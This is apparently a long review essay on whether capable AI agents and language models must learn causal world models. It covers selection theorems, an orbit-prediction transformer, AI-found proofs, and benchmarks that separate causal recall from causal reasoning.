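The estimate again comes from either-or choices. Suppose a robot faces a sticky door that opens on 20% of pushes. We ask the robot either to touch the left wall and then have at most k of its next 100 pushes succeed, or to touch the right wall and then have more than k succeed. A competent robot goes left if k is well above 20 and right if k is well below. The value of k at which it switches gives a rough estimate of how often the door opens. By the formula, if δ = 0.1, an agent that can handle goals of 101 steps must have this probability right to within 0.06. For goals of two steps the bound is 0.6, which is too loose to be useful.

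An agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action needn't have a world model. Richens and colleagues prove that nobody could work out any of the probabilities from its choices, even if they were perfect. They also trained agents in an artificial world with 20 states and five actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the models recovered from their choices were still fairly accurate as long as the agents did well on average.

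The world model may not specify the direction of causation. Suppose two warning lights always come on together when someone presses a button. An agent can know exactly what the button does without knowing whether the first light triggers the second or the second triggers the first. This makes no difference to any goal it can pursue with the button, but it would matter if somebody unscrewed one of the bulbs. Richens and colleagues conclude that coping with new environments takes more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar environment. Their proof also assumes that the agent can see the complete state of its world, which no robot or doctor can.

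Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, relaxed several of these conditions. He calls his results selection theorems, because they show which internal structure good performance selects for. The agent may choose at random, and it only has to do well on average over a set of test goals. Each test reduces to a bet between two outcomes, one of which has probability 1/2 + m. If the agent picks the worse option with probability w, the share of the possible success that it loses is

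δ = w × 4m / (1 + 2m)

For a bet at 70% against 30%, m is 0.2, so an agent that loses 10% of the possible success must pick the worse option 17.5% of the time. For a bet at 51% against 49%, even an agent that always picked the worse option would lose only about 4%. Good performance therefore shows that an agent knows which option is better only when picking the worse one would substantially reduce its success.

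Nayebi's theorems also cover agents that can't see everything. Such an agent must remember enough of its past to tell apart situations that look the same now but will turn out differently. In general, only the predictions that the tests depend on must be recoverable from the agent's behaviour, not the hidden workings of the world. Even when an agent can see everything, passing the tests guarantees that it knows about interventions but not counterfactuals, unless the world is deterministic. No theorem of this kind can show that an agent must know something its goals never test.

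### What this leaves open about language models

The theorems apply to agents with low regret over a whole family of interventions or goals. Language models are now very capable, but their high scores on many benchmarks don't establish that they have low regret over such a family, so the theorems don't show that they have causal models. Regret usually can't be measured, because nobody knows what the best possible performance would be.

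A language model's initial training also differs from the situations in the proofs, since nobody sets the model goals that take many steps. Later training of agents by trial and error comes closer to the 2025 theorem, but such an agent still sees only part of its surroundings. Even if it met the conditions for one kind of software task, the theorem would imply only that it had a model of that software, not that it understood medicine.

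Richens and colleagues also acknowledge that they prove only that the agent's behaviour encodes a world model, not that the agent uses the model to plan or knows in any deeper sense what it contains. A language model might act as if it knew that the pump dries the floor and still give a wrong answer when asked about it.

The theorems are more useful in reverse. If a system lacks a good causal model of its surroundings, it will handle at least one change to them badly. An examiner who suspects that a machine has only learned patterns should therefore change the conditions and see whether it still performs well.

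### Orbits without gravity

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, did something similar with a network that predicts the paths of planets. They chose this subject because of its history. In the 17th century Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which gave excellent predictions. Isaac Newton then found the law of force that produces the ellipses, which also applies to tides, cannonballs and planets that nobody has seen. If the sun lost most of its mass, we could predict from Newton's law that the planets would fly off, but the ellipses alone would give us no reason to expect this.

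The researchers trained a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, on ten million simulated solar systems. It learned to predict the planets' next positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999 (1 would be perfect), even for solar systems it hadn't seen. To find out whether it had also learned Newton's law, they trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet. A network that already represented masses and distances should pick this up quickly, because the force follows from them by a short formula:

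F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

The network predicted forces poorly. A program that searches for the formula that best fits a set of numbers turned its predictions into nonsense such as F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)). Repeating the search on five samples of solar systems gave five different laws. The same search found the correct law every time for a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities. Vafa and colleagues concluded that the transformer had learned a collection of rules of thumb.

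They found something similar with the board game Othello. Several networks had learned to name legal moves about 90% of the time or better. When the researchers trained one of them further to reconstruct the board, it often got the board wrong in ways that left the set of legal moves unchanged. The network had kept only as much of the board as its task required. Botvinick and colleagues recommended this kind of economical, task-specific model, but here it was a poor basis for new tasks. Networks whose learning followed the true board more closely did better on new questions about it, such as which player had more pieces.

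The orbit study is consistent with the theorems, because the network was good at one task under one set of conditions and nobody had shown that it could handle changes to the solar system. The study does refute the looser idea that a network which predicts well enough must have found the causes.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, attributed the failure partly to how Vafa and colleagues had encoded positions. They had cut each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own symbol. At the start of training, the network had no information about which intervals were close together, so it had to learn the layout of space. Liu and colleagues examined the trained network and found that it had learned this layout only roughly, so it couldn't work out the distances it needed to calculate gravity.

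They trained new networks on plain numerical coordinates, adding random noise to make the networks more stable, and varied how many of a planet's earlier positions the networks received. With 100 positions, the network represented the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). With only two, it represented the force almost perfectly (about 0.999) and the ellipse less well (about 0.9). Two positions are enough to predict the next one with Newton's law, because they give the planet's location and velocity.

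This is a good reply to the suggestion that such networks can't represent forces, but it doesn't show that causal knowledge comes with predictive success. The network with the longer view predicted better, because fitting a whole ellipse is less sensitive to noise, but it represented force less well. The causal version appeared only when people who already knew Newton's law restricted the network's input. The new test was also easier, because every simulated sun had the same mass and the network never had to learn what mass does. Liu and colleagues measured whether the network represented the force, not whether it could use the force for a new task. They speculate that the Newtonian network would do better in situations unlike its training.

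This result gives some support to each side of the 2017 debate. Without added assumptions, a generic network learned a Keplerian model, as Lake and colleagues might have expected. The remedy was to build in the mild assumption that what happens next depends on the recent past, rather than a physics engine. DeepMind's researchers were happy to build in general hints of this sort.

### Proofs without causes

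The most striking recent evidence of general competence comes from mathematics. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central claim about how closely computers can approximate the answers to hard problems (Scott Aaronson, *The Mathocalypse*, 2026). The same month Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams published an internal Anthropic model's proof that two standard assumptions about how fast certain problems can be solved are false. In November a proof made with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, open since 1859.

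These results seem to show intelligence if anything does. But they don't settle whether intelligence requires causal reasoning, because mathematics has no causes in Pearl's sense. Nobody can make 7 even and observe the effect on other numbers. Mathematics also has no hidden confounders and no experiments to randomize. Its implications can be reversed by negation, since "if A then B" always implies "if not B then not A". Causation works in one direction: turning the knob on a gas grill lowers the flame, but lowering the flame doesn't turn the knob. So a system could in principle achieve these results without knowing anything about how pumps affect floors.

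The systems that found the proofs may still know a great deal about pumps and floors, since writing a proof would not reveal it. Anyone who thinks *all* intelligence requires causal reasoning would have to argue either that these systems have such knowledge or that searching for a proof itself involves causal reasoning. There is a little truth in the second argument, because a system that tries another step after a proof checker rejects one is learning what its actions do, but simple game-playing programs learn that too.

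Even a proof about physics need not involve causes. In October OpenAI also released a computer-checked proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. A committee that included Douglas and Gross accepted the proof in November. Experiments are still needed to find out whether the theory describes nature.

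## Do language models reason about causes or recall them?

A proof doesn't show whether the system that found it understands causes, so that has to be tested with questions about causes. Language models answer many of these correctly, but their training text often already contains the answers. Feng, Qu and colleagues (2024), in *From Pre-training Corpora to Large Language Models*, counted 13,652 copies of "smoking causes lung cancer" in Dolma, the public text collection used to train the open language model OLMo.

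A model could correctly answer a question about smoking in several ways. It may have seen the test question and its answer during training, which researchers call benchmark contamination. It may know the fact from other text, or it may work out the answer from other things it knows. The answer is "yes" in every case, so a score on such questions doesn't show how the model reached its answer.

### Tests made of known causes

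The Choice of Plausible Alternatives (COPA), released in 2011, has 1,000 questions about everyday causes. Each gives a sentence and two possible causes or effects, and the test-taker picks the more plausible one. For example, given that a vase broke, the test-taker might choose between a cat knocking it off the shelf and someone filling it with flowers. The score is the percentage of correct answers, so guessing gets about 50%. COPA's creators looked for questions on which human judges agreed, so anyone with ordinary experience should do well.

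Online workers wrote the questions in e-CARE, a later test of the same kind, and not all of the roughly 21,000 are good. *A Critical Review of Causal Reasoning Benchmarks for Large Language Models* (Yang, Shirvaikar and colleagues, 2024) quotes one that asks for the effect of "He analyzed the composition of the soil" and gives the options "He discovered many different elements" and "He did it".

In *Distinguishing cause from effect using observational data* (2014), Mooij, Peters and colleagues collected the Tübingen cause-effect pairs, 100 pairs of variables from 37 datasets, to test statistical programs. One pair is the altitude and average temperature of weather stations. The program gets two columns of numbers without their names and has to decide which is the cause.

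The causal hierarchy theorem implies that identifying which of two variables is the cause from observations alone requires assumptions. One family of methods assumes that the effect equals some function of the cause plus random noise that is independent of the cause. Suppose X is the roll of a die, and a coin flip decides whether Y is X + 1 or X − 1. If we use X as the prediction for Y, the error is always exactly one, whatever X is. When we predict X from Y, the size of the error depends on Y. If Y is 4, X could be 3 or 5, but if Y is 7, X must be 6 and there is no error. Only the direction from X to Y fits the assumption, so the method identifies X as the cause.

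Mooij and colleagues got 63% of the real pairs right, give or take ten points, with one of the best such methods. *Latent Instrumental Variables as Priors in Causal Inference*, a 2020 paper, reached 83%. Scores on this benchmark are usually weighted averages, because several pairs can come from the same scientific problem. The answer key's compilers don't guarantee that every answer is correct.

### What GPT-4 did with the names

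In 2023 Emre Kıcıman, Robert Ness, Amit Sharma and Chenhao Tan tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on causal benchmarks in *Causal reasoning and large language models*. For pairs like those from Tübingen, the models were given only the variables' names, without any numbers. The models beat the best statistical methods on several public datasets. The researchers argued that language models use knowledge of the subject that statistical methods lack, such as the fact that a column of figures records height above sea level.

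"Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models" tested whether GPT-4 had seen the Tübingen benchmark before. Given part of the table, GPT-4 filled in 61% of the rest. It couldn't have worked out the contents of a particular table by reasoning, so it must have seen much of it in training. This doesn't prove that GPT-4 used the table to answer the benchmark's questions, since it could have learned from any geography textbook that mountains are cold. But its benchmark score can't serve as a measure of reasoning, an objection Zečević and colleagues also made in "Causal Parrots".

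Other experiments confirm how much the names matter. *Enhancing Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) tested GPT-4 Turbo on nine datasets. The model's average score was 0.69 out of 1 with both the numbers and background knowledge about the variables, 0.70 without the numbers, and 0.24 without the background knowledge, about the same as random guessing (0.25). The model gained nothing from the numbers, which are the only information a statistical method uses.

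Sharma later co-wrote a paper that is much more cautious about such scores. *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks* (Srivastava, Nagalapatti and colleagues, 2025) tested whether GPT-4 could rebuild well-known causal graphs from memory. It scored the answers by F1, which is 1 if the model lists every correct item and no wrong ones. Given only the name of a small graph called Cancer, GPT-4 listed all its variables (F1 = 1.00). Given the name and the variables of Cancer, Asia or Earthquake, it drew every arrow correctly. The name-only test is better evidence of memorization, because a model that knows some medicine could work out many of the arrows from the variables.

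They then collected four causal graphs that experts had published after the models' training data ended. On one about Alzheimer's disease, a language-model method scored 0.54, against 0.93 on the Asia graph. Part of that drop may come from the Alzheimer's graph itself, because the five experts behind it disagreed a good deal and it keeps the arrows that at least two of them drew. When Srivastava and colleagues gave the model the graph's name and variables and asked it to recall the arrows, it scored 0.00. It had apparently not memorized this graph, so whatever it got right in the other task came from general medical knowledge, and perhaps from some inference.

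A model that can recall many causes can still report causal links that don't exist. *Is ChatGPT a Good Causal Reasoner?* (2023) tested whether GPT-4 could identify which events in a text had caused which others. In one collection of texts, GPT-4 found 97% of the true links, but only 6% of the links it reported were real.

### How often the text repeats a fact

GPT-4's training text is secret, so nobody outside OpenAI can check what it could have recalled. Feng and colleagues therefore used two open models, OLMo and BLOOM, whose training text anyone can search. They asked the models about causal relations and counted how often each relation appeared in that text. On causal graphs about medicine, Arctic sea ice and car insurance, OLMo's accuracy rose with the number of mentions (a correlation of about 0.85 across frequency bands).

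Common causal relations may also be easier to work out, so Feng and colleagues made up 100 relations between nonexistent things such as "blaonge" and "goloneke". They inserted each into a collection of documents between 0 and 1,000 times and trained OLMo further on those documents. Accuracy again rose with the number of mentions, with a correlation of 0.97. This shows that repetition makes a model better at reporting a cause. The experiment does not test whether a model can also work out causes, because no person or model could know what a blaonge does without being told.

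### Questions about fresh events

The most obvious way to rule out recall is to ask about events that happened after the training data ended. GPT-3 and GPT-4 had already done worse on causal relations between events after January 2022 than on earlier ones. Chi, Li and colleagues built a benchmark this way, CausalProbe 2024, for *Unveiling Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), to test a distinction between two levels of causal reasoning. Level 1 is retrieving causal knowledge stored in the model or given in the question. Level 2 is deducing causal knowledge, including new knowledge, and is usually slower. The researchers hypothesized that language models only do level 1.

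The researchers downloaded news articles that the BBC and the *Guardian* published between 1 January and 29 April 2024, after all four models they tested had been trained. GPT-3.5 turned the articles into 3,461 multiple-choice questions, each with a short passage of background. For a harder version, GPT-3.5 summarized each article, extracted pairs of causes and effects, made up false pairs, and built the questions from both kinds of pair. The researchers then read every question and removed faulty ones. The table gives the percentage of questions each model got right.

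| | LLaMA 2 7B | LLaMA 3 8B | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COPA | 75.2 | 93.7 | 94.8 | 99.1 |
| e-CARE | 68.4 | 77.8 | 81.4 | 86.1 |
| CausalNet | 67.3 | 85.7 | 89.7 | 93.3 |
| Fresh news, easier | 61.6 | 71.5 | 73.2 | 75.8 |
| Fresh news, harder | 56.5 | 65.2 | 67.1 | 69.2 |

Claude 3 Opus, Anthropic's strongest model in early 2024, scored 99% on COPA but 69% on the harder news questions. Chi and colleagues concluded that the models were only doing level-1 reasoning.

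The fall is large, but I-don't-know-this-event is not the only possible reason for it.

Some of the drop must come from the questions being harder than COPA's, not only newer. CausalNet, which ChatGPT generated, is newer than e-CARE, yet three of the four models did better on it. The two news versions come from the same articles, so age can't explain why every model lost another five to seven points on the harder one.

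Chi and colleagues checked that people could answer the questions. Seventeen volunteers with at least a master's degree averaged 87% on 20 of the harder ones. The 13 who qualified then answered a sample of 260 questions. For 232 of these, at least two out of three volunteers gave the right answer. Claude 3 Opus scored 73% on those 232, so the models of early 2024 were worse than educated people at this task, whatever the cause.

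To make sure that the text was new to the models, Chi and colleagues also used a statistical test for contamination called Min-K% Prob. It looks at how improbable a model finds the least expected words in a passage. Text that the model has never seen should contain a few words that surprise it badly, while familiar text should contain fewer. The test takes the K% of words with the lowest probability and averages the logarithms of their probabilities:

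Min-K% Prob = average of log P(word | the words before it), over the K% least likely words

With the sign reversed, so that a higher score means the text was harder to predict, LLaMA 3's score at K = 10 was 16.6 for COPA and 9.0 for the easier news questions. Chi and colleagues read the lower score as a sign that the news questions were new to the model, but under the method a lower score suggests the model has seen the text before. The score is probably lower because GPT-3.5 wrote the news questions, and one language model's prose is easy for another to predict. The dates of the articles are much better evidence that the models hadn't seen them.

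Chi and colleagues acknowledge that a new event can still follow an old pattern. A model that correctly links a March 2024 flood to a school closure may be recalling the general rule that floods close schools. Wrong answers don't necessarily show poor reasoning either. *Composition Collapse* (2026) found that models' recall of single facts dropped by 55 to 72 percentage points for events after their training, so a test that doesn't supply the facts will mostly measure missing knowledge. Chi and colleagues supplied a passage with each question, and the models did better with it than without it.

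### Changing the names, the wording or the facts

Another approach is to replace the familiar words in a question with placeholders. Yu and Zhou (2026), in *Caliper*, did this with nouns, so that "smoking" and "cancer" might become X₁ and X₂. They argue that the change should not affect a model that reasons about structure. Among nine large, publicly downloadable models, including versions of Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek, accuracy fell from 81% to 63% on e-CARE and from 92% to 62% on CRASS, a set of 274 counterfactual questions with four options each.

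On these two tests, lower scores when placeholders replace real words are weak evidence that models recall causes rather than reason about them. For example, a question might ask whether a patient recovered because he took an antibiotic or because he took a bus. With placeholders, he took either X₁ or X₂, and no reasoner could choose between them without knowing which one was the antibiotic. CLadder is a fairer test because it states the probabilities needed to answer. On its questions about interventions, placeholders lowered the same models' accuracy by only about seven points, though they had been right just 64% of the time to begin with.

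Yu and Zhou also made the models answer immediately, without first writing out their reasoning (a chain of thought). DeepSeek-R1, which does write out its reasoning, lost about 15 points on e-CARE and 16 on CRASS, clearly less than the other models. Yu and Zhou did not test closed models, such as those from OpenAI and Anthropic.

*Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) explains that a model that has memorized an item may fail on a paraphrase, but will often keep its old answer after a small edit that changes the meaning. A model that reasons should keep its answer on a paraphrase and change it when the meaning changes. A test needs both kinds of edit, because a model that ignores the details of a question would pass the paraphrase test.

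Reversing a causal question is one way to change its meaning. Someone who understands that altitude affects temperature also knows that heating a mountain village won't lower its altitude. A system that only associates the two words might say that each causes the other. This is a real risk, since standard programs that represent a sentence's meaning as a list of numbers give "smoking causes lung cancer" and "lung cancer causes smoking" a similarity of 0.99 out of 1. Feng and colleagues always asked the question in both directions. Models also have a related weakness in how they store facts. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) cites work by Berglund and colleagues in which models that had learned "A is B" often failed to infer "B is A".

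The hardest questions for a model that only repeats what it has read are those whose right answer contradicts it. *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026) uses a benchmark called CausalT5K, in which the answer suggested by association is always wrong, and argues that a model that gets these questions right must be reasoning about interventions. But a model could also do well by always rejecting the obvious answer, so a test needs to include cases where that answer is right.

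### Which gaps have closed

COPA was no longer informative by 2024, when Claude 3 Opus answered 99% of its questions correctly. The drop in scores on fresh news was found in four models from 2022 to 2024, so it doesn't show how current models would do. Repeating the test today would settle little, because current models have almost certainly been trained on its articles, which date from early 2024.

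More recent evidence on fresh text is indirect. *LongSocialBench* (2026) tested 18 models on their understanding of long online discussions, some from 2008 to 2018 and some from early 2026. The models had no systematic advantage on the older discussions, and the six strongest closed models did about two points better on the new ones. The questions weren't about causes, and the old and new discussions came from different websites. Still, if the newest models depended on having read the material before, they should have done at least somewhat better on the old discussions.

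As of June 2026, downloadable models that answer without reasoning first still scored lower when familiar words were removed. It is unclear how much of this gap remains for the strongest models when they have time to reason. *MemoReason* (2026) offers one way to find out. It pairs factual questions with fictitious ones of identical structure, so any difference in score comes from what the model has memorized.

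### What a good benchmark needs

Yang and colleagues reviewed 39 datasets and tasks and concluded that many of them test retrieval. They propose four criteria:

- *Causal*: the questions concern interventions or counterfactuals, and not only correlations.
- *Open-ended*: the model produces its own answer instead of choosing from a list.
- *Scalable*: the test can add more factors step by step while keeping the same causal structure.
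- *Non-retrievable*: the setting is fictional or uninformative, so that the model can't look up the answer in memory.

They call all four desirable but not all necessary. COPA clearly fails the last three, and Chi and colleagues' news questions are multiple-choice and involve a single cause and effect. Open-ended questions matter because a model can often pick the right option by its resemblance to the question. *Causal Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) found that models did better when choosing between two options than when answering yes or no about one.

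The criteria also conflict a little. A fictional setting rules out retrieval, but it also rules out the knowledge that people use for real causal problems. Srivastava and colleagues object to purely artificial tests for this reason and prefer new scientific studies, which usually combine familiar variables with a few that nobody has examined.

### Is recall a defect?

An oncologist who tells a patient that smoking causes cancer is recalling a fact she didn't establish herself, and this doesn't make her a poor reasoner. Chi and colleagues concede that people also answer most benchmark questions from memory, and that reasoning (level 2) isn't always better than recall (level 1). Yang and colleagues say people differ from models because they could answer a similar question about a fictional situation by reasoning alone.

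Recalled causes are also useful. In *Using GPT-4 to guide causal machine learning* (2024), people comparing causal graphs rated the ones GPT-4 drew from variable names alone as the most accurate, just ahead of graphs by experts and far ahead of those from statistical programs. Srivastava and colleagues raised the score on the Alzheimer's graph from 0.54 to 0.67 by using the language model's guesses as the starting point for a statistical method, which combined existing knowledge with evidence from the data.

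Recalling a cause can mislead a model when that cause doesn't apply. Feng and colleagues give the example that rain causes flooding, which is true of a monsoon downpour in a city with poor drains but false of light rain in a city with good ones. The oncologist can adjust to such differences because she knows something about how the cause works. A model that has only the sentence will repeat it in both cities. It may also be influenced by how often people write a claim. The models in Feng and colleagues' study became less confident of a correct cause when their training text contained more copies of the reversed claim.

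*Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) defines memorization narrowly, as near-exact reproduction that survives only small changes of wording. By that definition, a model that knows a fact in any wording and can apply it to a new case has done more than memorize. So recall counts against a model only if the model can do nothing beyond it.

### A test that could settle it

A test of whether a language model reasons about causes or recalls them could be simple. The tester describes a greenhouse in which watering wets the soil and wet soil grows mould, then asks whether less watering would mean less mould. The tester then asks the same question about a second greenhouse, where wet soil switches on a dryer so powerful that the beds with the most water end up with the least mould. The right answer is now no, which contradicts common experience. Finally, the tester rewrites both descriptions with invented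 words for water, soil and mould, using equal numbers of each description so that yes and no are right equally often.

Suppose a model reasons correctly on a share p of the questions and answers from memory on the rest. Memory is right about the first greenhouse, wrong about the second and no better than a coin flip on invented words. The expected scores are then:

| | Only recalls (p = 0) | p = 0.7 | Always reasons (p = 1) |
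|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar words, ordinary facts | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Familiar words, contrary facts | 0% | 70% | 100% |
| Invented words: p + (1 − p)/2 | 50% | 85% | 100% |

The second and third rows each give an estimate of p. If a model scores 70% on contrary facts and 85% on invented words, both estimates are 0.7 and the mixture fits the results. If it scores 70% and 100%, it can reason correctly, but what it remembers sometimes overrides what it has just read.

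The test would need new questions each time, with varied structures, and the models would need room to think before answering. People should take the test too. If they also do worse on the second greenhouse than on the invented one, then they share the fault of letting memory override the description.

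## Benchmarks that make a model work out a causal answer

Some tests, unlike the greenhouse test, require the model to calculate an answer, such as the effect of treating an invented group of patients. Researchers give the model a causal graph with probabilities, a list of correlations, experimental results or a data file, and ask it for a causal conclusion.

### Questions that state the causal model

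CLadder, a benchmark that Zhijing Jin and colleagues released in 2023, has about 10,000 questions on all three levels of Pearl's ladder. Each question describes a small causal graph and some probabilities in words, and its makers computed the right answer from a structural causal model. *METER* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) quotes a question in this style, set in an imagined world that contains only a husband, a wife and an alarm clock. The husband sets the alarm 77% of the time. It rings 76% of the time if he sets it and 26% if he doesn't. The question is whether the alarm is more likely to ring than not. The answer is yes, because the probability that it rings is 0.77 × 76% + 0.23 × 26%, or about 64.5%.

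That question is about association, so it takes no causal knowledge. The treatment example can be recast in the same style and made harder. Zory stands for severity, glimt for the treatment and plon for recovery:

- Zory affects glimt and plon, glimt affects plon, and nothing else matters.
- Half of all people have zory. Of these, 80% have glimt. Of the rest, 20% do.
- Among people with zory, 50% of those with glimt have plon, and 40% of those without it.
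- Among people without zory, the figures are 90% and 80%.

| Level | Question | Comparison | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Is plon more common among people with glimt? | 58% against 72% | No |
| Intervention | Would plon be more common if everyone got glimt than if nobody did? | 70% against 60% | Yes |
| Counterfactual | Would people who have glimt have been less likely to have plon without it? | 48% against 58% | Yes |

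For the counterfactual, 80% of the people with glimt have zory, so without glimt, 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 80% = 48% of them would have had plon. This question has a definite answer because it concerns a whole group, unlike the question about a single severely ill patient.

A model that only compares the observed rates gets the second question wrong because the example contains a reversal. If plon had also been more common among people with glimt in the raw figures, a model that ignored zory would have answered yes, which is the right answer, for the wrong reason. On a yes-or-no test in which one question in five contained a reversal, a model that never adjusted for other variables would score 80%.

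Yu and Zhou's nine downloadable models got 64% of CLadder's intervention questions right, where guessing gives 50%.

*CounterBench* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,200 counterfactual questions that use made-up names such as "Ziklo". A simple question describes a chain in which X causes V1, V1 causes V2 and so on up to Y, then asks whether Y would occur without X. Harder ones change two events at once or add a confounder. The right answer is yes for half of the questions. Chen and colleagues first gave models the questions alone, then added CausalCoT, a set of instructions from the CLadder project that tells the model to write out the graph, identify the type of question, collect the known values and put the problem into symbols. The table gives the percentage of right answers.

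| | Plain question | With CausalCoT |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 50.6 | 49.1 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 51.6 | 59.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 51.9 | 74.2 |
| GPT-4o | 52.8 | 75.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 68.0 | 71.0 |

Such instructions improved seven of the ten models, and two of the strongest gained more than 20 points, so Chen and colleagues understate the improvement when they call it marginal for most models. With CausalCoT, 86% of the errors came from working out the consequences and only 12% from misreading the causal relations. Chen and colleagues then wrote their own instructions, which make the model trace the consequences one at a time and check the chain backwards. These raised Gemini 1.5 Flash from 68% on the plain questions to about 90%. Since the model itself did not change, the lower score reflected its approach to the problem more than its ability.

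These answers also depend on a convention. "X causes V1" implies that V1 wouldn't happen without X only if nothing else can cause V1. The structural model behind each question guarantees that nothing else can, but the question templates omit this condition, so someone who read the English correctly and answered "not necessarily" would get no credit.

Maasch, Hüyük and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional Causal Reasoning Evaluation in Language Models*, tested whether a model's answers about the parts of a causal path are consistent with its answer about the whole. Suppose glimt raises the chance of plon by 50 percentage points, plon raises the chance of drell by 40, and glimt affects drell only through plon. Then glimt must raise the chance of drell by 0.5 × 40 = 20 points. Answers of 30, 40 and 12 would be wrong but consistent, because 0.3 × 40 = 12. Answers of 50, 40 and 35 would be inconsistent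 as well as wrong. Maasch and colleagues calculated the effects from the models' answers to a series of questions instead of asking for the numbers directly.

Maasch and colleagues tested seven models from the Llama, Phi and GPT families on one mathematical word problem. As the causal paths got more complicated, every model made more errors except o1, the first of OpenAI's models trained to reason at length before answering. A single problem is limited evidence, and they present the test as a proof of concept. But the result agrees with those from CounterBench, where models from before o1 did much better when instructed to work step by step.

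### Questions that state only correlations

CLadder gives the model the causal graph. In *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?*, Jin, Liu and colleagues (2023) instead gave models a list of correlations and asked what they implied about the graph. Their benchmark, Corr2Cause, has about 208,000 questions. A typical short one describes a closed system of three variables, A, B and C. A and B each correlate with C. They are independent of each other, but become dependent once C is known. The model must decide whether it follows that A directly causes C.

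A and B must both cause C, as rain and a sprinkler both wet the grass. There must be an arrow between A and C and another between B and C, but none between A and B. If C caused both A and B, or if the arrows formed a chain through C in either direction, A and B would be correlated, but they are independent.

Suppose that A and B are correlated but become independent once C is known. A could cause B through C, B could cause A through C, or C could cause both. "A directly causes C" is true only in the first case, so it doesn't follow, and the right answer is no.

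A program wrote the questions. It listed all 6,325 distinct graphs with two to six variables, worked out which correlations each one implies, and grouped the graphs that imply the same correlations. There are six graphs with three variables, ignoring how the variables are labeled, but only five groups, because a chain and a common cause imply the same correlations. A claim counts as valid only if it is true of every graph in its group. The method assumes that there are no hidden common causes and that influences never cancel out exactly.

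About 85% of the claims in the test are invalid, so a program that always answered no would be right about that often. Jin and colleagues therefore scored models mainly by F1 on the valid claims, on a scale from 0 to 100. Random guessing scored 20. GPT-4 scored 29. It accepted 48% of the valid claims, but only 21% of the claims it accepted were valid. The best of the seventeen models, BART MNLI, scored 33. It is a much smaller and older network than GPT-4, trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

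Jin and colleagues then fine-tuned models on the benchmark's other questions. The best one, another small network called RoBERTa-Large MNLI, scored 95. Its score fell to 55 when they reworded the claims without changing the meaning, and to 68 when they only renamed the variables, so that A, B and C became Z, Y and X. GPT2-Large fell from 94 to 32 after the renaming. Since the logic of the questions had not changed, the models must have relied partly on the wording and the variable names.

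This is better evidence against fine-tuning as a way to teach causal inference than against language models in general. These models all date from 2023 or earlier, and none reasoned at length before answering. Jin and colleagues recommend the benchmark only for models that haven't seen it, but the questions have been public since 2023.

### Working out the rules from experiments

*ReplaySCM* (Batzoglou, 2026), a newer benchmark, gives models the results of interventions, not just correlations, and asks for the whole mechanism. Each problem is like a box with some switches and lights. The model gets several tables of results, each recorded after somebody forced certain lights or switches on or off, and has to write a rule for every light, such as "light 3 is on if light 1 is on and switch B is off". A program then tests the rules on those tables and on new interventions the model didn't see.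 Any set of rules that gives the right results gets credit, however it is written.

In the easiest version, the model knows the order in which causes come before effects. A harder version hides the order, and the hardest also hides which variables are the switches. The models had to answer directly, without running any code. Batzoglou compared them with a program that searches systematically for rules to fit the tables. These are the percentages of problems for which the rules fitted every table and also got every new intervention right:

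| | Order known | Order hidden | Order and switches hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 34 | 29 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 29 | 16 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26 | 12 | 3 |
| Search program | 60 | 54 | 56 |

The first two columns cover 250 problems each, and the last covers 100.

With the order hidden, the search program found rules that fitted all the tables for 90% of the problems, but got all the new interventions right for only 54%. The tables often fit more than one set of rules, so the program sometimes picked the wrong set. Even a perfect reasoner would sometimes have had to guess, so a score well below 100% is weaker evidence about the models' ability than it seems.

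Batzoglou checked this by adding experiments to 100 of the problems until his searches found no rival set of rules that fitted. After that, whenever a model's rules fitted all the tables, those rules also predicted every new intervention correctly. The models still found such rules less often when the order was hidden, so their main weakness is in finding the rules.

When the order was hidden, GPT-5.4 identified most of the direct causes (F1 of 0.89) but got the complete set right in only 28% of problems. One wrong cause can make the predictions wrong, so a nearly correct graph often scores zero.

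Models did much better when Batzoglou gave them a valid set of rules and asked for a different set that fitted the same tables, along with an experiment that would tell the two apart. Gemini 3.1 Pro managed this for 95% of the problems with hidden order, but by itself it had found rules that fitted for only 11% of them. It is evidently much better at working with a causal model than at finding one.

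The ban on running code matters because a model that could write its own search program might do about as well as the one in the table. That would be a fair way to solve the problem, but the test would then measure programming skill as much as causal reasoning.

### Analysing data as a statistician would

Epidemiologists and economists usually start with a file of measurements, not a list of correlations, and have to decide what to compare with what. *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces CausalPitfalls, a benchmark built around the mistakes people make at this stage, such as missing a Simpson's paradox or adjusting for a collider. It has 75 simulated datasets, each with more than 500 rows, and five versions of each question. The easiest version names the confounder and asks whether Simpson's paradox is present, while the hardest asks only whether the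 treatment affects the outcome.

Ten models answered either straight from the raw data or after writing and running code. The best was OpenAI's o4-mini, with 41% of the available points from the raw data and 43% with code. The scores by amount of help are more informative:

| o4-mini | Most help | Least help |
|---|---|---|
| From raw data | 61% | 18% |
| With code | 57% | 33% |

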